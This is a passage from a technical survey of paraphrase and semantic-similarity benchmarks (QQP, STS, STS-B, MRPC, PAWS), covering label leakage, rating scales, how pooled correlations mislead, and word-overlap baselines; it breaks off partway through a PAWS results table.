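With balanced classes, π is 0.5 and q equals p. If the counts indicate a 0.9 chance of "duplicate", a duplicate gets a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11 and a non-duplicate gets 1/0.1 = 10. Among 100 such pairs, the 90 duplicates have a total weight of 100, as do the 10 non-duplicates, so the counts no longer make either answer more likely. If 37% of the neutral collection are duplicates, the weights become 1.07 and 16.3, and duplicates make up 37% of the total weight.

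Researchers can use the weights in training, in testing or in both. Zhang and colleagues tried each combination, with accuracies averaged over ten training runs for the LSTM:

| Method | Ordinary test (%) | Weighted test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| The three counts | 79.6 | 54.4 |
| LSTM with ordinary training | 84.0 | 78.8 |
| LSTM with weighted training | 82.9 | 80.1 |

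Weighting removes most of the advantage of the three counts. It also reverses the ranking of the two LSTMs, so the unweighted test gives a higher score to the model that relies more on the sampling pattern. On the identical pairs, weighted training raised accuracy from 89.5% to 92.6%.

The improvement carried over to other datasets, though the evidence there is weaker. On SICK, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 66.1%. On MRPC it rose from 51.9% to 56.8%, but both figures are well below the 67% a system would get by answering "yes" to every pair.

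The method assumes that, in the neutral collection, the label is independent of the counts. It also assumes that the maker's intention depends only on the counts, not on the wording or the label, and that every combination of counts leaves both kinds of pair some chance of selection, since weighting cannot restore pairs that were never selected. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how far these assumptions hold for QQP, or how close the neutral collection is to the real world. The first assumption is doubtful for Quora itself, where a popular question probably has more duplicates than an obscure one.

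Small errors in the estimates can also have large effects. When q is close to 0 or 1, a slight change in it greatly changes the weight of the unexpected label. With the average set to 1, the weights for QQP run from 0.51 to 4,953. In a test set of 10,000 pairs, a single pair with the highest weight would make up about a third of the total weight. Zhang and colleagues say the three counts still score 54.4% on the weighted test because the estimates are imperfect.

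They released the weights and code as *Leakage Neutral Learning for QuoraQP* (2019) and recommended a particular copy of the dataset because several slightly different versions circulate. Few later users of QQP appear to have adopted the weights. A year later, Chen and colleagues reported ordinary accuracy and F1 and compared their results with the GLUE leaderboard. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) cites the paper but applies its own weighting method to discrimination in text classification.

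Even researchers who work on dataset bias have mostly studied a different shortcut in QQP, the tendency of duplicates to share words. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020) and *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (2023) both train on QQP and test on PAWS, a dataset designed to expose reliance on word overlap. *GAPX* (2022) comes closer to the concern about Quora's added negatives. It reports that methods for steering a model away from known biases have had limited success in paraphrase identification, and bases its own method on the observation that the negative pairs limit how well paraphrase models generalize.

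## How was the 0-to-5 similarity scale of the STS datasets defined and applied?

MRPC and QQP have only two labels, so a pair that differs in one detail and a pair with almost nothing in common can both count as "not equivalent". Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012) proposed a graded measure in *SemEval-2012 Task 6*. They point out that a vehicle and a car are more similar than a wave and a car, which a yes/no label cannot express. Their measure is also symmetric, unlike entailment, since a car is a vehicle but a vehicle is not necessarily a car.

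The STS organizers wanted one measure for many applications, including machine translation, summarization and question answering. *SemEval-2016 Task 1* (Agirre, Banea and colleagues, 2016) explains why intermediate scores matter for these applications. Software that grades translations should give partial credit when most of the meaning is right, and a summarizer may prefer a short sentence with roughly the right meaning to a long one that covers everything. The organizers also hoped STS would provide a common test for components that researchers had usually evaluated separately, such as methods for identifying what a pronoun refers to or which sense of a word applies.

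Researchers call the datasets from the yearly shared tasks STS12 to STS17. The figures for the English pairs come from Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*:

| Year | English pairs | Where the sentences come from | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5,250 | MRPC, video descriptions, dictionary definitions, machine translations | 3.5 |
| 2013 | 2,250 | headlines, definitions, machine translations | 3.0 |
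| 2014 | 3,750 | headlines, definitions, image descriptions, forum posts, news summaries, tweets | 2.8 |
| 2015 | 3,000 | headlines, image descriptions, students' answers, forums | 2.4 |
| 2016 | 1,186 | headlines, plagiarized answers, corrected machine translations, forum questions and answers | 2.4 |
| 2017 | 250 | image captions | 2.3 |

The task focused on other languages in its last year. Human translators put English captions into Arabic, Spanish and Turkish, and the organizers reused the English scores for the translated pairs.

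### The six points

Each point on the scale has a short definition and an example. These are the ones from 2017:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Completely equivalent | "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" |
| 4 | Mostly equivalent, with differences in unimportant details | "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" and "Two boys are playing a video game" |
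| 3 | Roughly equivalent, with important information different or missing | "John said he is considered a witness but not a suspect" and "'He is not a suspect anymore.' John said" |
| 2 | Not equivalent, but with some details in common | "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" |
| 1 | Not equivalent, but on the same topic | "The woman is playing the violin" and "The young lady enjoys listening to the guitar" |
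| 0 | Completely dissimilar | "The black dog is running through the snow" and "A race car driver is driving his car through the mud" |

Scores of 3 and 4 differ only in whether the details that differ are important, and the scale has no rule for deciding that. The couch is a minor detail in a sentence about video games, but it matters to someone searching for pictures of couches. The line between 2 and 3 needs a similar judgment, because both scores describe sentences that match in part. A rater who thinks the direction of flight matters will give the nest pair a 2, while one who thinks the main point is that the birds flew together could defend a 3.

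Even the official examples are open to dispute. Most of them first appeared in *SEM 2013 shared task* (Agirre, Cer and colleagues, 2013), where the example for 4 was "In May 2010, the troops attempted to invade Kabul" and "The US army invaded Kabul on May 7th last year, 2010." The sentences differ on whether the army invaded the city or only tried to, which is hard to call an unimportant detail. The example stayed in use until 2016, and Cer and colleagues then replaced it with the one about the two boys.

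Agirre, Banea and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 10*, added a Spanish task with a scale from 0 to 4. They merged points 3 and 4, explaining that the distinction "entails a subjective judgement" and that they wanted unambiguous instructions. The Spanish task of 2015 also used the merged scale, but the English tasks kept all six points throughout. SemEval's *Semantic Textual Similarity*, the 2017 task page, nevertheless calls assessing equivalence "trivial for humans".

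The definition of 0 also changed slightly. In 2013 and on the 2014 task page, SemEval's *Semantic Textual Similarity for English*, a 0 meant that the sentences were on different topics. The 2014 paper changed this to "completely dissimilar".

### From ordered descriptions to numbers

In 2016, Agirre and colleagues described the labels as ordinal, meaning that they have an order but their definitions don't make the step from 3 to 4 the same size as the step from 0 to 1. In most years, however, a pair's final score was the average of five people's ratings, and averaging treats all the steps as equal. The score of 4.6 for the two headlines about an ammonia leak, for example, could come from three ratings of 5 and two of 4.

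The assumption that the steps between scores are equal can change which of two pairs ranks higher. Suppose five raters all give one pair a 3, and another pair gets 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1. The averages are 3.0 and 2.8, so the first pair ranks higher. If the step from 3 to 4 were one and a half times as large as the others, each 4 would count as 4.5, the second pair would average 3.1, and the order would reverse. Spearman's correlation doesn't avoid this problem, because it ranks the pairs by their averages. A middling score can also come from raters who disagree, as with the second pair, which averages close to 3 although nobody chose the description for 3.

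A median uses only the order of the ratings, and it would be 3 for the first pair and 4 for the second. The organizers used the median for the English pairs in 2016 but went back to the average in 2017.

The STS organizers measured systems by Pearson's correlation throughout. In 2013 and 2014 they argued that it was more informative than Spearman's because it accounts for the size of differences between scores, which is an advantage only if those sizes are meaningful. MTEB now uses Spearman's correlation for STS.

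In their 2012 paper, Agirre and colleagues did not determine whether the written definitions made ratings more consistent than a plain 0-to-5 scale would. They evaluated systems only on the numerical scores and left the use of the definitions to future work.

### Who rated the pairs

Most raters were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In 2012 they earned $0.20 for each batch of five pairs. A batch took about 115 seconds in the last round of collection, or 23 seconds per pair. By 2016 they earned $1 for a batch of 20 pairs, and Cer and colleagues kept the same instructions and format in 2017. Each pair received five ratings.

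To catch careless work, the organizers rated some pairs themselves and mixed them in with the others. In 2012 they dropped workers whose ratings correlated below 0.5 with the organizers' ratings. In 2013 they used another service, CrowdFlower, which told workers when they had rated one of these test pairs wrongly and explained why. This presumably taught the workers the organizers' sense of what counts as important.

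When Agirre and colleagues tried CrowdFlower again in 2014, after it had stopped recruiting through Mechanical Turk, the average correlation between one worker and the rest was only 0.23. The same task on Mechanical Turk itself gave 0.74. There, with few exceptions, 90% of each worker's answers on the test pairs were within one point of the organizers' answers. That is close agreement on a six-point scale, but one point is also the whole distance between an important difference and an unimportant one. (A later section covers how far disagreement between raters limits the scores that systems can reach.)

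### How the organizers chose the pairs

Almost all sentence pairs drawn at random would score 0, so the organizers looked for pairs likely to share some meaning. In the early years they mainly used string similarity, a measure of how closely two texts match as sequences of characters. For the 2012 news pairs, they divided the MRPC pairs into paraphrases and non-paraphrases, then took equal numbers within each group from five bands of string similarity between 0.4 and 0.8. For headlines, half the pairs came from the same news story and half from different stories, with both halves spread from low to high string similarity.

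In *SemEval-2015 Task 2*, Agirre, Banea and colleagues (2015) added a step after rating, in which a program selected 3,000 of the 8,500 rated pairs. The program favored an even spread of scores, agreement between raters, and pairs that were difficult for simple string matching, though the organizers note that these goals partly conflict. In 2016 the organizers tried to include up to 42 pairs for each of the six labels in every dataset, and preferred pairs on which more raters had chosen the median label. The even spread of scores in these sets therefore results from selection, like the share of duplicates in QQP, and some of the pairs that raters found hardest to agree on are missing.

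In 2016, the organizers began using word vectors to select sentence pairs. They found about half of the candidates by shared words, giving rare words more weight, and the other half by summing the GloVe vectors of each sentence's words and taking the cosine similarity of the two sums. In 2017 they used only the vector method, applying it to captions from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled for entailment. They made new pairs so that nobody could use the existing entailment labels to guess the similarity scores.

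The vector method tends to select sentences with related vocabulary. It can find pairs that use different words for the same things, which string matching would not, but it misses sentences that express the same idea in words with dissimilar vectors. Because it sums word vectors, it also ignores word order. Two sentences with the same words in different roles have a similarity of exactly 1, so the method readily selects them, and they include some of the most difficult pairs of 2017.

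The method is also nearly identical to a standard baseline among the systems under test, which compares averaged GloVe vectors. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so the cosine between two sums is the same as the cosine between two averages. If all the selected pairs have a high GloVe similarity, the baseline's similarity values will vary less, and it will probably score lower than it would on a wider sample. But the effect on the STS Benchmark should be small, because at most 504 of its 8,628 pairs (6%) come from datasets that used word vectors for selection.

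### What is in the STS Benchmark

Cer and colleagues assembled STS-B to give researchers a common set for comparing systems:

| Genre | Sources | Training | Development | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | MRPC, headlines, news summaries | 3,299 | 500 | 500 | 4,299 |
| Captions | descriptions of videos and images | 2,000 | 625 | 625 | 3,250 |
| Forums | forum posts, answers from question sites | 450 | 375 | 254 | 1,079 |
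| Total | | 5,749 | 1,500 | 1,379 | 8,628 |

(One table in the paper has 525 test captions, but the detailed breakdown and the totals both require 625.)

News makes up 57% of the training pairs in STS-B but only 36% of the test pairs, while captions make up 45% of the test pairs. The forum pairs in the training set are discussion posts, but the forum pairs in the development and test sets are answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The forum part of the test set therefore also measures how well a system trained on STS-B performs on unfamiliar material.

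MRPC supplied 1,500 (17%) of the STS-B pairs, including 250 in the test set. Results on the two benchmarks are therefore not fully independent, and training a model on MRPC may expose it to some of the STS-B test sentences. STS-B leaves out the dictionary definitions, tweets, students' answers and machine translations used in the yearly STS tasks.

Cer and colleagues advised researchers to use the test set sparingly, and only after finalizing a system's design and settings. The test set is still in use, and Hugging Face's *STSBenchmark* page lists it as an MTEB task.

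### How mixing genres changes a correlation

STS-B combines all its genres in a single correlation. If the genres have different average scores, the result can be much higher than the correlation within any of them. Here is a made-up example with three captions and three translations, rated by people and by two systems:

| Pair | Human score | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
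| Caption 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Caption 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Translation 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Translation 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Translation 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| **Pearson, captions only** | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Pearson, translations only** | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Pearson, all six pairs** | | 0.89 | 0.24 |

The two systems order the pairs within each genre equally well. System 1 also gives translations higher scores than captions, as people do, and its overall correlation rises to 0.89. System 2 scores both genres at the same level, and its overall correlation falls to 0.24. A third system that gave every caption a 1 and every translation a 4, without comparing any sentences, would reach 0.88.

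In the first shared task, in 2012, Agirre and colleagues initially combined the five test datasets into one list and computed a single Pearson correlation. The winning system scored 0.82, but its average correlation across the separate datasets, weighted by size, was only 0.68. The same team also entered a version that gave random scores on two of the datasets. It ranked eighth on the combined list and 71st by the weighted average.

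After participants complained that the overall scores did not match the individual ones, the organizers added two more measures. One was the weighted average. The other fitted a straight line to each system's scores on each dataset, to bring them as close as possible to the human scores, and then joined the datasets. This second measure made the problem worse. The best line for random scores is almost flat, at the dataset's average human score, so a system can get a correlation of 0.59 using only which dataset each pair belongs to. About 35% of the variation in human scores (0.59 squared) is between the datasets rather than within them.

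Joining datasets does not always raise a system's score. The organizers' word-overlap baseline scored 0.31 on the joined list and 0.44 by the weighted average, and BERT-whitening also did worse with pooling. The effect depends on whether a system's scores rise and fall with the average similarity of each genre.

From 2013 the organizers ranked systems by the weighted average, but STS-B returned to the single correlation. Its pairs come from years with average scores between 2.3 and 3.5, so the same effect is possible. Cer and colleagues report one overall correlation per system and none for each genre, so the size of the effect is unknown. Two encoders with the same STS-B score may therefore differ in how well they order the pairs within a genre.

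### The 2017 results

Cer and colleagues published these scores with the benchmark (Pearson correlation times 100):

| System | Type | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECNU | combination of seven models | 84.7 | 81.0 |
| BIT | word information content and word vectors | 82.9 | 80.9 |
| InferSent | sentence encoder | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| Sent2Vec | sentence encoder | 78.7 | 75.5 |
| SIF | weighted word vectors | 80.1 | 72.0 |
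| Word2vec | averaged word vectors | 70.0 | 56.5 |
| GloVe | averaged word vectors | 52.4 | 40.6 |

ECNU, the best system, averaged the scores of four neural networks and three models built on hand-made features. These features included shared word sequences, edit distance and alignments between the words of the two sentences, so ECNU worked as a pair classifier and had more information than an encoder. Two years later, Sentence-BERT scored higher with one vector per sentence, reaching 84.67, though this score was measured by Spearman's correlation.

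GloVe's low score is a poor measure of what word vectors can do. LexVec, another set of word vectors, scored 55.8 when Cer and colleagues took a plain average of its vectors. SIF, which used closely related LexVec vectors but weighted the words and removed the 15 directions in which the sentence vectors varied most, scored 72.0. Much of the gap between averaged word vectors and trained encoders in 2017 therefore came from how researchers combined and compared the vectors.

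Systems that did well elsewhere did poorly on machine translations. One part of the 2017 task consisted of 250 English sentences paired with Spanish translations, most of them by machine. The best correlation was 34, and ECNU got 33.6. BIT, which came second overall, scored 11 at most. On Spanish–English pairs of captions, the best system scored 83.

The differences in these pairs are small. Of the 250 pairs, 53% had the top score of 5, 12% had a 4, and only 13% scored below 3. When most scores are this close together, a system has to detect small changes in meaning to get a high correlation, and telling related sentences from unrelated ones does not help. Cer and colleagues took the result as a sign that such distinctions are difficult and important for some applications.

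Other features of the test made it harder. A single expert rated each pair, so rating errors could not be averaged out, and the English sentences averaged 19.4 words, against 8.7 in the English captions. Many systems translated the Spanish back into English before comparing the sentences, which could hide the errors they were supposed to detect. Cer and colleagues suggest that Pearson's correlation may be a poor measure for such data.

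An earlier result suggests that the narrow range of similarity scores caused much of the poor performance. In 2016 one dataset paired machine translations into English with human corrections, and the organizers had aimed for equal numbers of pairs at each point of the scale. The best system scored 87 and the median system 81. Those pairs were easier partly because they were all in English, but the results show that systems could handle machine-translated text when the differences in meaning ranged from none to total.

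## How far does word overlap alone get?

Sentences that mean the same thing usually share words, so a program that only counts shared words can do fairly well on these benchmarks. Its score is a useful baseline because reaching it requires no knowledge of what the words mean.

Two measures of lexical overlap are common. Let A and B be the sets of different words in the two sentences. Jaccard overlap is the number of words found in both sentences, divided by the number found in at least one:

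$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The other measure turns each sentence into a word-presence vector. This vector has one position for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 if the sentence contains the word and a 0 if it doesn't. The cosine of two such vectors simplifies to

$$\cos = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and both ignore word order. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, give three short sentences that show the problem. Here are two of them compared with "Flights from New York to Florida":

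| Sentence | Same meaning? | Jaccard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flights to Florida from NYC" | yes | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/√30 = 0.73 |
| "Flights from Florida to New York" | no | 6/6 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 |

"NYC" counts as a new word although it names the same city, and reversing the direction of travel does not lower either score. Both measures therefore rank the wrong flight above the paraphrase.

### What overlap scores on the benchmarks

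Cer and colleagues used the word-presence cosine as the official baseline for the 2017 STS task. On the English pairs, its Pearson correlation with the human scores was 0.728, compared with 0.855 for the best system. The baseline therefore accounts for 53% of the variation in the human scores, and the best system for 73%. More than 20 of the 77 English submissions scored lower than the baseline.

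On the machine-translation pairs, the baseline scored 3.2 after software translated the Spanish into English, and even the best system reached only 34. Two translations of one sentence can differ in many words without differing in meaning, so word overlap is a poor guide to similarity there.

For the yes/no datasets, the overlap baseline comes from the 15 surface features that Zhang, Bai and colleagues used on QQP and other datasets. Ten are counts and percentages of shared words, first for all words and then separately for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Four are BLEU scores, which measure how many runs of one to four words the sentences have in common, and the last is the difference in length. (The longer runs carry a little information about word order, so this is slightly more than pure overlap.) The table gives accuracies in percent:

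| Dataset | Training pairs | Always the same answer | Surface features | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 4,000 | 66.5 | 73.9 | 70.6 |
| SICK (similar or not) | 5,000 | 50.3 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| QQP | 384,000 | 50.0 | 68.2 | 82.6 |
| SNLI (three labels) | 549,000 | 33.7 | 47.7 | 77.6 |

On MRPC, the surface features beat an LSTM that processes the full text. But the LSTM loses or ties only on datasets with a few thousand training pairs, so its MRPC score is probably due as much to a shortage of training data as to other properties of the dataset.

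Several models do no better than the surface features even though they learned from other text first. Peng, Weir and Weeds (2022), in *Towards Structure-aware Paraphrase Identification with Phrase Alignment Using Sentence Encoders*, measured 70.4% on MRPC for the cosine similarity of BERT's averaged vectors, with a threshold chosen on the development set. Conneau and Kiela's figures of 72.7% for averaged GloVe vectors and 76.2% for InferSent are both within three points of the surface features. A score in the mid-seventies on MRPC is therefore weak evidence that an encoder captures more than those features do.

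QQP leaves more room above the surface features, but much of it is within reach of a model that knows about words and almost nothing about sentences. Zhang, Baldridge and He trained an encoder on QQP that represents a question only by its single words and pairs of adjacent words. It reached 83.2%, compared with 90.5% for BERT. Unlike a plain count, such an encoder can learn that two different words have similar meanings. (It may also have benefited from questions that recur in the data.)

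### Why paraphrases share more words in some datasets than in others

Peng and colleagues measured the average Jaccard overlap in four datasets:

| Dataset | Paraphrases (%) | Non-paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TwitterURL | 29.3 | 7.7 |
| MRPC | 56.0 | 42.6 |
| PAWS, from Wikipedia | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| PAWS, from Quora | 95.2 | 96.8 |

TwitterURL pairs tweets that link to the same news article, regardless of their wording, so its non-paraphrases include pairs with almost no words in common. Its paraphrases probably share more words because many people tweet an article's headline with small changes.

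MRPC's filters removed near-copies and pairs with few words in common, which kept word overlap within a narrower range for both paraphrases and non-paraphrases. The two groups still differ by 13 points on average, with many exceptions. The difference probably remains because most of the negative pairs have extra content in one sentence, which adds words that the other lacks. *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation on Semantic Similarity* (2023) reports a correlation of just over 0.28 between MRPC's labels and shared vocabulary.

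The overall Jaccard overlap for MRPC is 51%, well below the mean overlap of 0.7 that Dolan and Brockett cite. The choice of measure can account for a gap this large. If two 20-word sentences share 14 words, each has 70% of its words in common with the other, but their Jaccard overlap is 14/26, or 54%.

In PAWS, overlap is high and nearly equal for both labels by design, and the next section covers how that changes the results.

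QQP is not in the table, but Zhang, Baldridge and He found the same tendency there. Few of the related questions that Quora used as negative pairs have high overlap. About 1,000 pairs in QQP contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those are duplicates, compared with 37% of the whole dataset. A model trained on QQP therefore has only about 200 examples to learn from that questions with the same words can differ in meaning.

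Other ways of collecting pairs give paraphrases with very little overlap. *PARADE* (2020) pairs definitions of computer-science terms, such as "the lowest level of code made up of 0s and 1s" and "binary instructions used by the cpu". Both define machine code, but they share only the word "the", so their Jaccard overlap is 1/15. MRPC's filters would have rejected this pair.

### Is overlap a legitimate cue?

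A test cannot show understanding if word overlap is enough to pass it. Critics of these datasets sometimes confuse this point with the mostly mistaken claim that a system should not rely on overlap.

Word overlap is evidence about meaning, because people who describe the same thing tend to use the same words, and most sentences on unrelated subjects share little beyond words like "the" and "is". In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) compared five commercial encoders with measures based on matching words or characters. The best simple measure scored 0.591 on agreement with human judgments of summaries, and the best encoder scored 0.682. The gap was much larger for sorting documents into topics (0.209 and 0.483), where two texts can belong together without sharing much vocabulary.

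The same benchmark shows what goes wrong when overlap is enough. One of its tasks adds irrelevant text to a document or deletes part of it, and gives high marks to a measure whose similarity score falls in proportion to the change. Jaccard overlap scored 0.905 and the best encoder 0.794. Goel and colleagues count this among the limitations of encoders in understanding meaning. But if someone deletes a tenth of a document's distinct words, its Jaccard overlap with the original falls from 1 to 0.9 by arithmetic, whichever words they were. An encoder may have good reason to react less to the loss of a minor detail than to the loss of the main point. **A high score on a task that word counting can solve is no evidence of understanding, and a low score is weak evidence against it.**

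Word overlap alone isn't enough for a top score on MRPC, QQP or STS, so the margin above the overlap baseline must come from something else. It could come from matching synonyms, as the word-based encoder's result on QQP suggests, and a single average doesn't show which pairs a system gets right.

There is also direct evidence that encoders give overlap too much weight. Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, fitted a linear equation to the similarity scores of several systems, including Sentence-BERT:

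$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{meaning} + \beta \cdot \text{syntax} + \gamma \cdot \text{overlap} + \delta \cdot \text{word forms} + \text{error}$$

"Meaning" is the human rating of the pair, and all variables are scaled to have the same spread. The coefficient γ measures how much extra shared words change a system's score for pairs that people rate as equally similar. It would be zero for a system that followed the human ratings perfectly, even if overlap and meaning were strongly correlated. On STS-B it ranged from 0.14 to 0.67. Some of this may reflect errors in the ratings, since overlap can stand in for similarity that the raters missed.

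According to the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), Nikolaev and Padó found that encoders' similarity scores depend more on whether two sentences share the nouns that name their participants than on whether they share predicates.

### Scoring only the pairs where overlap misleads

One remedy is to keep the existing human ratings and drop the easy pairs. Wieting, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019) did this with the STS sets of 2012 to 2016 in *A Bilingual Generative Transformer for Semantic Sentence Embedding*. They measured differences in wording by the word error rate, which is the edit distance in words divided by the length of one sentence, averaged over both directions. Word order affects this measure, but the reversed flight still incorrectly gets a lower error (0.67) than the paraphrase (0.92).

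Their Hard STS test has two parts, each drawn from an extreme fifth of the pairs by wording:

- Pairs with very different wording that people rated 4 to 5, such as "Other ways are needed" and "It is necessary to find other means" (rated 4.5, Jaccard 0.10).
- Pairs with very similar wording that people rated 0 to 1, such as "How long can you keep chocolate in the freezer?" and "How long can I keep bread dough in the refrigerator?" (rated 1.0, Jaccard 0.46).

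Scores collapsed. Sentence-BERT averaged 70.9 on the full STS sets, but 23.9 on the differently worded pairs and 3.6 on the similarly worded ones. The new encoder in the paper, BGT, which learned from English–French translations, scored 73.1, 22.5 and 46.6. (The paper's text and its examples attach the names of the two parts the opposite way round. The assignment here follows the examples, which also fit the paper's more detailed results.)

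These low numbers are easy to misread. Within each part the human ratings span a single point, which by itself lowers any correlation. A wider breakdown in the same paper allows a fairer comparison, because it includes easy pairs with the same range of ratings. SP, the other encoder here, averages the vectors of word fragments and cannot represent word order:

| Pairs | Number | SP | BGT |
|---|---|---|---|
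| All | 13,023 | 74.1 | 75.3 |
| Similar wording, rated 3–5 (easy) | 2,079 | 42.2 | 43.0 |
| Different wording, rated 3–5 (hard) | 937 | 14.4 | 20.0 |
| Different wording, rated 0–2 (easy) | 1,380 | 49.9 | 51.5 |
| Similar wording, rated 0–2 (hard) | 404 | 54.9 | 63.6 |

Even on easy pairs the correlations are only 42 to 52, so much of the drop comes from the narrow range of ratings. Differently worded paraphrases are still harder, since BGT's correlation is 20 on them and 43 on easy paraphrases. But among pairs with low ratings, both encoders did better on the "hard" ones than on the easy ones.

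The hard pairs are more useful for telling encoders apart. BGT leads SP by 1.2 points on the full data, by at most 1.6 on the easy pairs, and by 5.6 and 8.7 on the two sets of hard pairs. The lead on the full data is much smaller than on the hard pairs because the hard pairs in the table make up only about 10% of the data.

Hard STS also can't detect whether an encoder ranks the "other means" pair above the "bread dough" pair, the mistake that word overlap causes, because it computes a separate correlation within each part.

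*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether models treat sentences as similar in meaning because they share words. Each item has three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but differs in meaning, as in the flights example. A model succeeds only if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. A model that assigned distances at random would succeed a third of the time.

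Two recent embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor mostly changes a name or other entity. On SugarCrepe++, which alters descriptions, they did best when the main object changed. They did poorly when the only change was to an attribute such as color or size, or to a relation such as who does what to whom. Training on similarity has therefore taught these encoders to detect a changed name among many identical words, but not yet to detect smaller changes reliably.

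Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2025) take a related approach in *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning* with STS3k, a set of systematically controlled sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. They too found that leading transformers matched the pattern of human ratings poorly.

Some dataset makers now check for overlap before release. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports the accuracy of a rule that guesses the label from Jaccard overlap alone. The rule guesses "entailment" for pairs with the highest overlap, "contradiction" for the middle and "neutral" for the lowest. It was right for 57% of the unfiltered pairs, 54% of the normal version and 40% of the hard version. Chance would be 33% if the three labels were equally common.

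## What happens when word overlap no longer gives the answer away?

A model trained on QQP can score better on it by treating shared words as a sign of shared meaning, because few of the non-duplicate pairs have the same words. Zhang, Baldridge and He created PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) to remove that advantage. Its 108,463 pairs, based on sentences from QQP and Wikipedia, have high word overlap whether or not they are paraphrases.

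### Building pairs that share their words

Most of the non-paraphrases start with word swapping. A program tags each word in a sentence with its part of speech and marks the names of people, places and organizations. The tags form a template, in which an adjective's slot can take only an adjective from the same sentence, and a place name's slot only a place name. The program fills the slots from left to right, using every word exactly once. At each step it keeps the 100 partial sentences that a language model considers most probable. It accepts the best new sentence s′ only if

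$$LM(s') \ge LM(s) - 3$$

where s is the original sentence and LM is the logarithm of the probability that the language model assigns. If the logarithm is natural, the new sentence must be at least a twentieth as probable as the original. "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?", while ungrammatical jumbles fail the test. Only about 3% of the candidates passed. Extra rules removed nearly all swaps that only reorder a list, such as "A and B" and "B and A".

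Annotators then corrected or rejected the new sentences without seeing the originals. Raters judged 67% of the swapped Quora pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs to be non-paraphrases. A dataset made only of swaps would therefore let models use the opposite shortcut and treat identical words as a sign of different meaning.

Back-translation supplies the missing paraphrases. Translation software turns a sentence into five German versions and each of those into five English ones, which gives up to 25 candidates. Zhang and colleagues kept candidates whose word counts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original's, and used an inversion rate to favor those with a changed word order. To compute this rate, a program matches the words that the two sentences share and finds the fraction of pairs of matched words that appear in opposite orders. In the paper's example, six matched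 words form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, of which 9 are reversed, so the rate is 9/15 = 0.6.

The inversion rate measures reordering, not meaning. It is 5/15, or 0.33, for the questions about good and bad people. It is slightly higher (11/28, or 0.39) for "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" and "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia", which do mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues sampled the back-translations so that at least half had a rate above 0.02. The rest may differ only in a word or two, like a pair in which one sentence says a musician "formed" a band and the other says he "founded" it.

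Raters accepted 95% of the back-translated pairs as paraphrases. If all paraphrases came from back-translation and all non-paraphrases from swapping, a model could learn to recognize the method instead of the meaning. A balancing rule reduces this risk by pairing the products of the two methods with each other. Take a made-up original, "Tom taught Jerry", with the swap "Jerry taught Tom" and the back-translation "Jerry was taught by Tom". The swap and the back-translation form a new pair, and its label follows from the labels that the raters gave to the other two:

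- If the original means the same as both new sentences, the new pair is a paraphrase.
- If it means the same as only one of them, as here, the new pair is a non-paraphrase.
- If it means the same as neither, the program leaves the pair out, because two sentences that differ from a third may still match each other.

The Wikipedia part has 65,401 pairs, 44.2% of them paraphrases. The Quora part has 12,665 pairs, and only 31.3% are paraphrases because translation software handled Quora questions too poorly for back-translation. The other 30,397 pairs are additional Wikipedia swaps for training.

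### What the agreement filter removes

Five raters judged each pair, and Zhang and colleagues kept it only if at least four agreed. This removed 12% of the swapped Quora pairs and 8% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs. One removed pair consists of the question "Why is the 20th-century music so different from the 21st music?" and the same question with the centuries reversed. Three raters said the meaning had changed. But if one century's music differs from another's, the reverse is also true, so the two questions arguably mean the same thing.

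MRPC keeps doubtful pairs like this one and lets a third rater decide. PAWS covers only the clear cases, so a high PAWS score is no evidence that a model judges doubtful pairs as people do.

The filter also misses some errors. In one PAWS pair labeled a paraphrase, one sentence has "Sarah married Lea Thomas Wright Hill" and the other has "Thomas Wright Hill married Sarah Lea".

### Missing ability or missing data?

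Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP, then again on QQP plus about 12,000 Quora-based PAWS pairs. They tested both versions on 677 other PAWS pairs from Quora. These are the 2019 results in percent, where AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision that needs no threshold:

| Model | QQP accuracy | PAWS accuracy, QQP training | PAWS accuracy, QQP + PAWS training | PAWS AUC-PR, before and after |
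|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 27.1 → 27.3 |
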